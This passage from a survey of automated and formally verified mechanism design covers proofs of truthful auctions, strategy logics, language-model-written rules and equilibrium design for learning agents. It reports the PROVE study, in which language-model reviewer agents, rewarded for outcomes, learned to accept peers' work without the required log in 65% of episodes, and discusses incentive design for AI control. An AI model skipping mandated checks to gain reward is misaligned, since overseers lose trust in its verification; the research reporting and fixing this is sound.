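The first two are assumptions, and the third is the claim to prove. The tool breaks the claim into smaller ones and passes them to automatic solvers. Given suitable assertions on the subroutines, the tool automatically verified the rule of Clarke and Groves. This was the first formal proof that the rule is truthful.

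The main test in the 2015 paper was a construction by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a rule with a Bayesian guarantee of honesty. It processes each agent's report separately:

1. It mixes the report with m − 1 types drawn at random from the known distribution, and treats these m types as buyers.
2. It draws another m types at random and treats them as goods. A good's value to a buyer is what an agent of the buyer's type could expect to gain if the algorithm received the good's type as its report.
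3. It uses the rule of Clarke and Groves to match buyers with goods and to set prices.
4. It passes the type matched with the agent's report to the algorithm in place of that report, and charges the agent the price.

The matching gives the agent a reason to be honest if the values in step 2 are right. Those values assume that the types the algorithm receives for the other agents follow the original distribution. This assumption holds if the other agents are honest, because each matching assigns every randomly drawn good to exactly one buyer, and an honest agent's type is a random draw from the same distribution as the other buyers.

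The solvers proved all but three of the smaller claims. Barthe and colleagues proved two of those three by hand in a proof assistant. They proved the third, the claim about the distribution, by rewriting the program step by step until it was a single random draw. The tool also accepts some assertions as axioms, such as that if one quantity is never lower than another, its average is at least as high. A false axiom could let the tool accept a false theorem.

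The proof covers every algorithm a designer might plug in, so a language model could write the algorithm without anyone having to verify it for incentives. However, the designer would need to know the distribution of types, and the proof assumes that the program computes the expected values exactly.

### Logics for describing what agents can achieve

A designer can also write down the wanted properties in a formal logic and let a computer check whether a rule has them. In 2007 Michael Wooldridge and colleagues advocated using an existing logic, Alternating-time Temporal Logic, to reason about incentive rules. It can state what a group of agents is able to bring about, but it cannot compare payoffs or express that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, address properties such as strategyproofness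 and budget balance, which involve both strategies and quantities. Their group uses Quantitative Strategy Logic, which can state, for example, that strategies s₁, …, sₙ form an equilibrium:

for every agent i and every strategy t, uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies.

The same formula can serve as a specification for building a rule. In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022) show how to construct a rule automatically from a formula when the number of possible actions is limited or when agents take turns. The designer must choose the formula carefully, because a rule can satisfy a formula that requires only at least one good equilibrium and still have bad ones.

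*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) says the high complexity of checking such formulas hinders practical tools. Simplifying the problem first can help. Kerber and colleagues describe how Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos simplified the second-price auction by recording only whether each bid was below, equal to or above the bidder's value. A general-purpose checker then verified the auction for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second, but the researchers had to prove by hand that their simplification left out nothing important.

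### Rules written by language models

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) let a language model write part of a rule. The model receives earlier programs and writes a new one, and an evaluation program scores each new program so that the search can build on the best. The model's code does not have to be truthful, because hand-written code around it corrects its output.

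In one experiment, the model decides who wins a single item. The surrounding code then applies the repair that the same three researchers used on small neural networks. It charges the winner the highest bid that would have lost, or sells nothing if the winner bid no more than that. An integer program found this price exactly for the networks, but for arbitrary code, Liu and colleagues search for it by starting from a bid of 1 and lowering it in steps of 0.00001 until the bidder loses.

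This scan can miss a losing bid between two steps. Suppose the model's code refuses bids between 0.700001 and 0.700002 but otherwise sells to the bidder at any bid above 0.5. The scan then sets the price at about 0.5. A bidder who values the item at 0.7000015 loses by bidding that value, but could bid 0.71 and gain about 0.2. The code therefore only approximates the repair, which is strategyproof in theory.

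In a second experiment, four bidders compete for two identical items, and there is no seller to keep the payments. The model's code calculates how much to return to each bidder, using only the other bidders' bids. If the total would exceed what the auction collected, the surrounding code reduces the refunds. If the size of this reduction depended on a bidder's own bid, the bidder would have a reason to lie, so the surrounding code subtracts the largest reduction that any bid by that bidder could have caused.

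Liu and colleagues prove by hand that, whatever code the model writes, the resulting mechanism is strategyproof and never pays out more than it collects. The proof takes the maximum over every bid from 0 to 1. If a program tried only a finite list of bids, honest bidding would still be optimal, because each bidder's refund would depend only on the other bids. But the program might miss the largest reduction and pay out more than it collected.

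With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the auction collects 0.8 on average. The best rule found this way returned 0.58, or 0.59 when the search imitated a trained neural network. An earlier hand-designed rule returned 0.49. The neural network itself returned 0.63, but its weights are much harder to interpret than a few lines of Python.

People can draw wrong conclusions even from readable code. In another auction, the model wrote a rule that gives the item to the higher bidder if that bid is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues write that this rule allocates the item the same way as a standard auction with a reserve of 0.5, but earns more because the repair gives it different prices. The published repair calculates prices from the allocation alone, so two programs with the same allocation must get the same prices. Either the two allocations differ somewhere, or the extra revenue has another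 cause.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "strategyproof" in a weaker sense. Its system, LLMMech, writes rules that place facilities on a line from 0 to 1, and each agent wants a facility nearby. Placing a single facility at the average of the reported locations gives agents a reason to lie. If agents at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 report honestly, the facility goes to 0.5, but the agent at 0.9 can move it to 0.53 by reporting 1. Placing the facility at the middle report, which is 0.4 here, is strategyproof.

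LLMMech scores a rule by the agents' average distance from the nearest facility, and adds a penalty of 1 if the measured gain from lying exceeds a threshold. To measure the gain, it draws sample locations for the agents and tries a finite number of lies for each agent. It averages each agent's best gains across the samples and takes the highest of these averages. This average can be small even if an agent could gain a lot by lying in a rare case. Thach and colleagues call their rules "empirically strategyproof" and acknowledge that no finite sample can establish strategyproofness.

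In one setting with two facilities, LLMMech's average distance was 0.023, matching a benchmark that ignores incentives. The best hand-designed rule in the comparison averaged 0.034. A result this good needs a proof or a stronger search for lies. Because the rule is short and readable, a person could attempt the proof.

*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) uses a similar search to find rules that decide which public projects a city should fund. It scores each rule on more than 600 real cases, using voters' total utility and a measure of fairness to groups with shared preferences. Neither score measures what a voter could gain by lying.

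Even a rule that maximises total utility can reward lying. Suppose the budget covers either a park or a clinic. One voter values the park at 3 points and the clinic at 2, and the other voters' totals are 5 for the park and 7 for the clinic. The clinic wins by 9 points to 8 if everyone reports honestly, but the park wins if that voter claims to value it at 10. The rule then maximises total reported utility, but not the voters' true total utility.

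### Checking a model's proofs with another model

In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) compared three ways to check a model's work on a mechanism for university grading. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof alone, following strict instructions to justify every step. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's claims, Koren judged the objections, and simulations tested some of the results. In the third, several agents worked on separate tasks, and a reviewing agent had to approve each part.

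The pair of models worked on grade inflation, which arises partly because generous grades attract students. An instructor with average grade G and share s of the enrolment has the payoff

αG + β log s − (ξ/2)(G − G₀)².

The three terms represent the instructor's taste for generous grades, the benefit of attracting students and the penalty for departing from the professional standard G₀. The proposed mechanism pays the instructor −β log s + h, where h depends only on the other instructors' grades. This cancels the enrolment term, so the instructor's best average grade is G₀ + α/ξ, whatever the others do.

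Claude had also claimed that these payments could balance the budget, but Codex showed that they cannot. With two instructors who each grade either high or low, balancing the budget would require h₁ + h₂ to equal β log(s₁s₂) for every pair of grades. Since h₁ depends only on the second instructor's grade and h₂ only on the first's, the total of h₁ + h₂ over the two cases where the grades match must equal its total over the two cases where they differ. But if the instructor who grades higher gets 3/4 of the students, s₁s₂ is 1/4 when the grades match and 3/16 when they differ, so the two totals cannot be equal. *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions* (2014) contains an Isabelle proof of a related result for second-price auctions. The proof also constructs a finite set of bids on which balance fails.

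Codex refuted two other claims, both about a method that adjusts grades for course difficulty. Claude had claimed that, in every sample of grades, one version of the method removes any advantage of choosing an easy course. Codex found a counterexample with two students and two courses, so this version removes the advantage only on average. Claude had also claimed that this version was necessary to remove the advantage on average, but the standard method already does so.

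In the multi-agent project, the reviewing agent rejected a scheme intended to reward honest grading. The scheme scored each grader against a number unrelated to what that grader had observed. In a test, always reporting the same grade scored higher on average (−1.130) than grading honestly (−1.348).

The solo proof looked the most finished, although it had been checked the least. The comparison covers only one problem, and each method produced a different mechanism, so it can't show how often each kind of check catches errors. Codex also raised many false objections, and Koren warns that the surviving mathematics is still unverified.

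A proof assistant would be a stricter check than a second model. None of these design systems returned a machine-checked proof with its rule, although AI systems can write such proofs. Koren describes one project that translated a large part of a topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics in roughly two weeks. He notes, however, that equilibria and incentive constraints are not yet routinely formalised. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in choosing what to prove.

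### The property proved and the property wanted

A machine-checked theorem can still rest on a poor model. Kerber and colleagues suspect that economists' biggest errors have come from poor models and from mistakes in data or code, and they know of no disaster caused by a mistaken proof.

The Clarke-Groves rule, for example, is strategyproof if each agent submits one report, but this theorem doesn't cover a bidder with two accounts. Suppose two items are for sale. A rival bids 1 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, and another bidder values the pair at 0.8. That bidder loses if it bids honestly, but it could open two accounts and bid 1 for the first item from one and 1 for the second from the other. The accounts would win both items because their bids add up to 2. Each account pays the best total the others could reach without it, minus what the others get when it takes part. Both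 amounts are 1, so the bidder gets both items for nothing.

A model can also contain a wrong number. Koren's payment to instructors cancels the benefit of enrolment only if the university knows β. If the true β is smaller than the university assumes, attracting students costs instructors money, and they have a reason to grade more harshly. Even with the right β, the average grade is α/ξ above G₀, so if the university wanted an average of G₀, the proof would be correct but would not establish the property it wanted.

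People may also lie even when honesty is their best strategy. Barthe and colleagues cite a system that matches psychology students in Israel with graduate programmes. Nearly 20% of its applicants clearly misrepresented their preferences, although no lie could help them. Barthe and colleagues hope formal proofs will persuade participants to be honest. A software agent could run the proof checker itself, but it would still need to confirm that the theorem applies to the auction it is about to enter.

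A designer can test a formal statement on rules with known properties before anyone tries to prove it. A definition of strategyproofness should hold for the second-price auction but fail for the first-price auction and for a program that never returns an outcome. These tests can expose a badly written definition, but they would not have revealed the bidder with two accounts, because the model cannot represent such a bidder.

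## Looking for equilibria the designer did not intend

A rule can have bad equilibria alongside the intended one, as the second-price auction does, or its only equilibrium can be bad. Suppose two agents each choose whether to help with a shared task or to shirk. Each earns 4 if both help and 2 if both shirk. If only one helps, the helper earns 0 and the shirker earns 5. Each agent earns more by shirking whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to shirk, although each would earn more if both helped.

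The designer promises each agent a bonus of 1.5 if both help. The table gives one agent's payoff with no payments, with this bonus, and with a further promise of 2.5 to an agent that helps alone.

| This agent | Other agent | No payments | Bonus if both help | Bonus, plus 2.5 for a lone helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Shirks | Helps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helps | Shirks | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
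| Shirks | Shirks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the bonus alone, mutual helping becomes an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner helps earns 5.5 by helping and only 5 by shirking. But an agent whose partner shirks still does better by shirking, so mutual shirking remains an equilibrium. A certificate for mutual helping would not reveal this. Mutual shirking is also hard to escape, because an agent does better by helping only if it expects its partner to help with probability above 0.8. Potential-based shaping could not remove it, because it preserves bad equilibria along with good ones.

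The further promise does remove it. Helping now earns 0.5 more than shirking whatever the partner does, so mutual helping is the only equilibrium. Nobody helps alone in that equilibrium, so the designer never pays the 2.5, and the total cost is 3, the same as with the bonus alone.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz study promises of this kind in *K-Implementation* (2011). An outsider promises payments that depend on what everyone does, but cannot fine the agents or take away any of their actions. An action is dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. The promises achieve a wanted result at cost k if, whenever all the agents avoid dominated actions, that result occurs and the outsider pays at most k in total.

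For a single wanted combination of actions, the lowest possible k is the sum of what each agent would gain by deviating from it in the original game. Each agent here would gain 1 by shirking while the other helps, so the lowest k is 2. The designer can reach it by paying each agent 1 if both help and promising a lone helper slightly more than 2. An agent is then indifferent between helping and shirking when the other helps, so a cautious designer pays each slightly more than 1. If the wanted combination is already an equilibrium, the lowest k is 0, because the designer only needs to promise payments for combinations the agents won't play.

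The designer has to observe each agent's action, and the agents have to believe the promises. A designer who sees only whether the task got done may be unable to tell a lone helper from its partner. Agents that are still learning will sometimes help alone while they experiment, and the designer then has to pay.

### Full implementation

In the help-or-shirk game, the designer knows the payoffs and always wants the same outcome. In other problems, the outcome the designer wants often depends on something only the agents know. Suppose two teams want the same server, and the designer wants it to go to the team that values it more. Team A always values it at 3. Team B values it at 2 in a quiet week and at 4 in a busy one. Both teams know what kind of week it is, but the designer doesn't. Full implementation requires one rule, fixed in advance, under which every equilibrium gives the server to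 A in quiet weeks and to B in busy ones.

No rule without payments can do this. Each team wants the server in both kinds of week, so each ranks the possible outcomes the same way in both. Any messages that form an equilibrium in a quiet week therefore also form one in a busy week, and they lead to the same outcome.

Full implementation requires a condition known as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants outcome x in one situation and something else in another. Some agent must then have an alternative y that it likes no more than x in the first situation but strictly more than x in the second. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025), which studies full implementation for agents that learn, calls this agent a "whistle-blower". The condition is necessary because an equilibrium that produces x in the first situation must not be an equilibrium in the second. Some agent must therefore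 gain by changing its message in the second situation, even though the same change would bring no gain in the first.

Payments can supply the missing alternative. Suppose team B may take the server for a price of 3. B would lose 1 by taking it in a quiet week but gain 1 in a busy week, so B has a reason to object if A gets the server in a busy week. But *Price & Choose* (2022) gives an example of an efficient choice rule that violates Maskin's condition even with payments.

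With three or more agents, the condition is also sufficient if the designer wants every outcome that all agents, or all but one, like best. *On amending the Maskin's sufficiency theorem by using complex numbers* (2010) restates the theorem and the rule used to prove it. Each agent reports the situation, an outcome and a whole number. If everyone agrees, the rule picks the outcome the designer wants in the reported situation. A single dissenter can get a different outcome, but only one that it would not prefer if the others were telling the truth. In all other cases, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome.

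The contest over numbers, known as an integer game, is meant to eliminate unwanted equilibria. When the agents disagree, anyone who dislikes the result can name a higher number, so no disagreement is an equilibrium. Economists object that this works only because there is no highest number. If the program capped the numbers at a million, all the agents could name a million, and none could then go higher. Without a cap, the theory predicts that the agents won't settle on a disagreement, but not what they will do instead. Learning agents might keep raising their numbers. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, economists still lack a general theory of full implementation by simple, finite rules when agents don't know one another's preferences.

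John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that rules with several stages can implement almost any choice, even one that violates Maskin's condition, provided the agents know one another's preferences exactly and reason correctly at every stage. But Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues later proved that if the choice violates Maskin's condition, an arbitrarily small doubt about what the others know can bring back bad equilibria. A designer who checks such a rule only under perfect mutual knowledge could therefore approve one that fails. The theorem covers rules with finitely or countably many strategies. The rule in *Price & Choose* has uncountably many, and it still produces efficient outcomes under the kind of doubt studied in that paper.

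### The cost of checking for bad equilibria

If agents don't randomise, a computer can find every equilibrium of a small game by trying each combination of actions. Two agents with 20 actions each have 400 combinations, and each combination has 38 possible deviations. Equilibria in which agents randomise are harder to find. One method solves a linear program for every pair of action sets that the two agents might mix between. With 10 actions per agent there are about a million pairs, and with 20 about a trillion.

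Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with a given property is NP-hard for many natural properties, such as a minimum payoff for the players. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives a single construction that proves this for several properties, even when both players have the same actions and payoffs. The construction also shows that counting the equilibria is hard. As with profitable lies, a bad equilibrium is easy to confirm once found, but for two-player games in general there is no known short proof that none exists. This makes dominance valuable. In the help-or-shirk game, two comparisons per agent rule out every other equilibrium.

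The problem gets harder when agents act over time. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies how hard it is to decide whether some equilibrium produces a course of events with a given property. A designer can use this test to check for an unwanted property, and if the answer is no, no equilibrium produces it. The paper expresses properties in Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which describes how events unfold over an endless run, as in "every request eventually gets an answer", or in GR(1), a restricted part of LTL for statements of the form "if these things keep happening forever, so do those". Agents may want either to make a formula true or to get the highest average payoff per step.

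| What agents want | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An LTL formula | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| A GR(1) formula | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| A GR(1) formula | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Highest average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can take time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. No method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, even if P equals NP. PSPACE-complete problems need memory that grows only polynomially with n, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. All these results assume that agents can see the full state of the system. If they can't, no procedure solves the problem in general.

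For agents that want a high average payoff, the method calculates each agent's *punishment value* instead of listing strategies. This value is the highest average the agent can secure if all the others act against it. A course of events results from some equilibrium if no agent could secure a higher average against such punishment by departing from that course at any step.

Repeating a game can add equilibria that the designer did not intend. In the help-or-shirk game with the bonus and the promise of 2.5 to a lone helper, helping is the dominant action in any single round. But suppose the two agents play the game forever. The worst an agent can do to its partner is shirk, and the partner can then secure 2.5 by helping alone. Any pattern that gives both agents an average of at least 2.5 can therefore be an equilibrium. For example, they could shirk together in five rounds out of six and average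 2.58, each keeping to the pattern because the other would otherwise shirk forever.

Raising the promise to 5.5 solves this. An agent that always helps would then average 5.5 whatever its partner does, and both agents can average that much only by helping in almost every round. But a promise of 7 would be too high. The agents could take turns helping alone and average 6 each, and the designer would pay 7 per round instead of 3.

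### Changing the incentives of an existing game

A designer who finds a bad equilibrium may be unable to rebuild the system but may still be able to add rewards. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) gives the designer a fixed budget to divide among agents and states. An agent collects the reward assigned to it at a state each time the system enters that state. The weak version of the problem is to find rewards under which some equilibrium has the property the designer wants. The strong version requires every equilibrium to have it, and also requires at least one equilibrium to exist, because otherwise a game with none would pass.

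*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot travels back and forth between two opposite corners. A move costs 1, and reaching the next corner earns 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through one of the two middle squares, so each robot averages 0.5 per move. If both always use the same middle square, they keep colliding. This is an equilibrium, because neither robot can raise its average by switching to the other square.

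The designer can remove it by assigning each robot a different middle square and adding 1 to its reward for every corner it reaches through that square. A robot that follows its assigned route then averages a reward of 1 per move, and any other behaviour averages less in the long run. In every equilibrium, the robots eventually keep to separate squares.

The robots might still collide a few times first. The designer required only that they not collide infinitely often, and a few early collisions don't change a long-run average. If even one collision is unacceptable, these rewards are not enough.

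To solve the strong version, the procedure takes one way of spending the budget and calculates what each agent could secure by deviating. It then removes every move at which some agent would gain by deviating, and searches the remaining moves for a run that lacks the property the designer wants. The number of ways to spend the budget grows quickly, and is already about 30 million with two agents, ten states and 10 units to spend.

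| Requirement | Property in LTL | Property in GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium has the property | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Every equilibrium has it, and at least one exists | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is the rewards and the replies are the equilibria. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than NP-complete ones. For LTL, the strong requirement doesn't change the complexity class, because checking a formula is already as hard as any problem in that class.

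#### Rewards that depend on the past

Fixed rewards for each state can't always separate good behaviour from bad. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) instead uses reward machines, which are small programs with finite memory that set each reward according to what has happened so far. In the paper's example, a robot can carry goods to a destination through a left or a right corridor, but the right one is under maintenance. Each delivery is worth 2 to the designer, plus 1 if the robot uses the left corridor. The robot gains nothing from delivering, so in the worst equilibrium it shuttles between the start and the right corridor, and the designer gets 0.

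Paying the robot 1 for every arrival at the destination would also reward trips through the right corridor. Each round trip takes three steps, so the designer would get (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3 per step, from those trips. A reward machine can record which corridor the robot used and pay only for arrivals through the left one. The robot then always goes left, and the designer gets (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3 per step, even in the worst equilibrium.

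Rewarding every second delivery raises this to 5/6, and rewarding every hundredth raises it to 0.997. No machine is best, because the designer can always reward deliveries less often. These figures assume an agent that cares only about its long-run average and already knows the rule. If only every hundredth delivery is rewarded, a robot learning by trial and error would have to make 100 correct deliveries to get its first reward.

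Najib and Perelli therefore look for a machine whose result is within a chosen margin of the target. Their method adds the designer to the game as an extra player whose moves are the rewards. It then uses binary search to narrow down the designer's payoff in the worst equilibrium, or in the best one if the designer is optimistic. In both cases, the whole problem takes polynomial time if a solver for NP-complete problems can answer each step.

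Memory gives the same advantage with taxes. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) proves that taxes that depend on past behaviour can achieve strictly more than taxes that don't. Its agents put reaching a goal ahead of keeping costs low, so no tax, however high, can make an agent give up a goal it can reach.

### Peer scores and coupled rewards

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) design incentives for AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. One of their designs scores each agent's report against the other's. In their example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents see the signal H. In state 0, one agent, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The designer wants each agent's action to match the state, but the agents always prefer action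 1.

The rule assigns both agents action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. It prevents disobedience with an unlimited penalty and cancels the agents' preference for action 1, so they care only about the score. An agent that reports H scores 7/9 if the other reports H and 1/9 if the other reports L. An agent that reports L scores 1 if the other reports H and −1 if the other reports L.

Honesty is an equilibrium. If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H, so it gets 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H.

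The rule also has an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. Suppose the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H, whatever they see. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. The rule then always recommends action 0, which is right only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium of their scoring rule but leave robust full implementation to future work.

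Their coupled rewards do have a unique equilibrium. Two agents both observe a number θ, and the designer wants each to choose an action equal to θ. Agent i has a bias bᵢ and would rather choose θ + bᵢ. The designer doesn't know the biases but knows a curve that links them, b₂ = f(b₁), where f is continuous and strictly decreasing and f(0) = 0. If one agent's bias is positive, the other's is therefore negative. The rewards depend only on the difference between the two actions, D = a₂ − a₁, and on a small number η that the designer chooses. Proposition 8 of the paper shows that the only equilibrium is

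a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁), a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁).

Both actions approach θ as η shrinks. The proof shows that each agent's payoff has a single peak for any given action by the other. In an equilibrium both agents must be at their peaks, and only one pair of actions meets this condition.

The rewards are simplest when the biases are exact opposites, so that b₂ = −b₁. Each agent then pays a penalty for disagreement of

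½(1/η − 1)D².

If the biases are 2 and −2 and η is 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D². With this penalty, the agents choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2 instead of θ + 2 and θ − 2. The penalty brings their choices close together, and they end up near θ because the biases are equal in size and opposite in sign.

For other curves, a simple penalty would bring the agents together in the wrong place, so the rewards include a correction based on the curve. In equilibrium, D/η equals b₂ − b₁. This difference and the curve together determine both biases, which the rewards offset.

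The correction depends on how accurately the designer knows the curve. Suppose the designer assumes the biases are exact opposites and uses the simple penalty, but the biases are 1 and −3. The game still has a unique equilibrium, but the agents' average action is θ − 1, however small η is. If both biases are 1, both agents choose θ + 1 and incur no penalty. Two agents with similar training might well share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to couple the rewards when no known curve links the biases.

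### When the reward makes the unwanted behaviour optimal

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is the only equilibrium. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that each do a task and then review the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept the work only after receiving the complete log of how the other did it. In one setting, the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, while a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so the agents should always reject the work.

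The reward favored accepting work without the log, which broke the rule. An agent earned 10 if its verdict matched whether the work was correct, and the work was correct about 87% of the time. Accepting without the log therefore earned 8.7 on average, and rejecting earned 1.3. These averages don't depend on the other agent's verdict, so accepting unchecked is the dominant action for agents that care only about reward. The agents followed the rule in the first episode, but the feedback repeatedly marked their rejections as wrong. Over ten episodes, both accepted without the log 65.0% of the time.

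A penalty for accepting faulty work is an obvious remedy, but its size would have to depend on how good the agents are. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If the work is correct with probability p, rejecting without the log is better only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty λ must be larger when the agents are more reliable. It must exceed about 11 if they are correct 87% of the time, and 196 if they are correct 99% of the time.

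Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on the evidence. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, so rejecting is better for every p. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything. After training on this reward, both agents accepted without the log in only 1.0% of episodes, with no detectable change in their success at their own tasks. The agents still saw the original reward and feedback during these tests, so they still had an incentive to accept without checking.

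The new reward gives a weaker incentive to read the log carefully. An agent that accepts everything once the log has arrived still averages a reward of 0.74 when 87% of the work is correct. Luo and colleagues also tested a setting where agents could send complete logs. The published rates imply that the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work in that setting, compared with 18 of 26 before training.

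## Testing the rule on agents that learn

In the help-or-shirk game with a bonus of 1.5, mutual helping is an equilibrium, but helping earns more than shirking only if the other agent helps with probability above 0.8. Suppose two learning agents start by helping half the time. Helping then earns 2.75 on average and shirking earns 3.5, so both agents shirk more often, which makes helping earn even less. They drift to mutual shirking even if both start by helping 75% of the time, where helping earns 4.125 and shirking earns 4.25.

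If the agents start at different probabilities p and q, the outcome depends on both. Suppose they adjust at equal speed and in very small steps, using the exponential-weights method described below. Apart from starts with p = q, the border between the two outcomes is the curve on which

p⁴(1 − p) = q⁴(1 − q).

If one agent starts with a 0.6 probability of helping, the other has to start above about 0.93 for the pair to end up helping each other. Only about 11% of possible pairs of starting probabilities lead to mutual helping. A certificate that mutual helping is an equilibrium would be correct, even though most learners would never reach it.

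### What no-regret learning guarantees

A no-regret learner earns, on average, almost as much as the best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a standard method called exponential weights. The learner gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well, and picks each action with a probability proportional to its weight. If payoffs lie between 0 and h and there are k actions, the expected regret per round after n rounds is at most

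2h√(ln k / n).

With two actions, payoffs up to 5.5 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.09.

Low regret doesn't imply a good outcome. Two agents that always shirk have no regret, because an agent that switched to helping would help alone and earn 0. Two agents can also have no regret while missing the good outcome half the time. If both help in even rounds and both shirk in odd ones, each averages 3.75, whereas it would have averaged 2.75 by always helping and 3.5 by always shirking.

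This alternating pattern is a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. Ordinary no-regret learning guarantees only that average play approaches the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. For example, suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.5 to each. If they tie in every round and use the three moves equally often, each averages 0.5. Neither has any regret, because playing the same move in every round would have averaged only 0.17. But either agent would have gained by playing paper in the rounds where it played rock, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

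A learner with no *swap regret* would notice this, because it compares its results with those of every such replacement. If all agents learn this way, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Hartline notes that a known construction turns any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that no-regret and no-swap-regret learners are the same when there are only two actions.

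These sets can be easier to check than ordinary equilibria. Let z(a) be the share of rounds in which the agents play the combination of actions a, and let r be the most regret per round that any agent has. Every run of play then satisfies

Σₐ z(a)[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ −r, for every agent i and every fixed action a′ᵢ.

A designer can find its worst-case average payoff by minimising Σₐ z(a)V(a) subject to these conditions, which is a linear program. The minimum is a lower limit on what the designer gets from any learners with that much regret. With two agents and 20 actions each, the program has 400 unknowns and 40 regret conditions. Finding the worst ordinary equilibrium, by contrast, is NP-hard. For the game with the 1.5 bonus, the program's solution is mutual shirking. If the designer also promises 2.5 to a lone helper, helping always pays 0.5 more than shirking, so each agent shirks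 in at most a share 2r of the rounds.

The guarantee applies to averages, and play may never settle. Suppose an auditor wants to inspect when a worker cheats, the worker wants to cheat when nobody inspects, and one side's gain is the other's loss. If every win and loss is worth 1, the only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. Learners that use exponential weights circle around this equilibrium. Frequent inspection discourages cheating, so the auditor inspects less, and cheating rises again. The averages approach the equilibrium, but a designer who looks only at averages would miss the periods in which the worker almost always cheats.

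Some learners don't have low regret. A follow-the-leader learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. Suppose two identical robots choose between two squares, and each earns 1 if they choose different squares and 0 if they collide. If both follow the leader and break ties the same way, they switch squares together and collide in every round, although staying on either square would have earned each robot about 0.5 per round against the other's actual moves. Hartline proves that every deterministic learner can have this much regret against some sequence of payoffs. Copies of one AI system could easily fail in the same way if they don't randomise.

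### A rule whose correlated equilibria are all good

A designer can look for a rule whose equilibria all give the desired outcome, so that it doesn't matter which one the learners find. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* proves that such a rule exists for every goal that meets Maskin's condition, provided that the agents know one another's types and the rule can use payments. Every correlated equilibrium of the paper's rule gives the desired outcome, and nobody pays a fine. Learners with no swap regret therefore approach that outcome without calculating an equilibrium.

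Each agent reports twice. The first report states its own type and everybody else's, and the second proposes a complete description of the situation. The rule then works as follows:

1. It draws a proposer and a checker at random, who may be the same agent, and looks up the outcome the designer wants in the proposed situation.
2. If the checker's own stated type would make it prefer a preset alternative, the rule treats this as a challenge and usually carries out the alternative.
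3. After a challenge, the rule occasionally lets one agent's stated type choose from a separate list of options. Each type strictly prefers its own option on the list, so agents have a reason to state their own types honestly.
4. An agent whose proposal another agent's report would challenge pays a fine larger than anything it could gain from a different outcome.

This leaves one kind of lie, a proposal that only the liar would object to. The rule therefore also fines an agent whose proposal conflicts with what the others say about its type. A very small additional fine gives the others a reason to report that type correctly.

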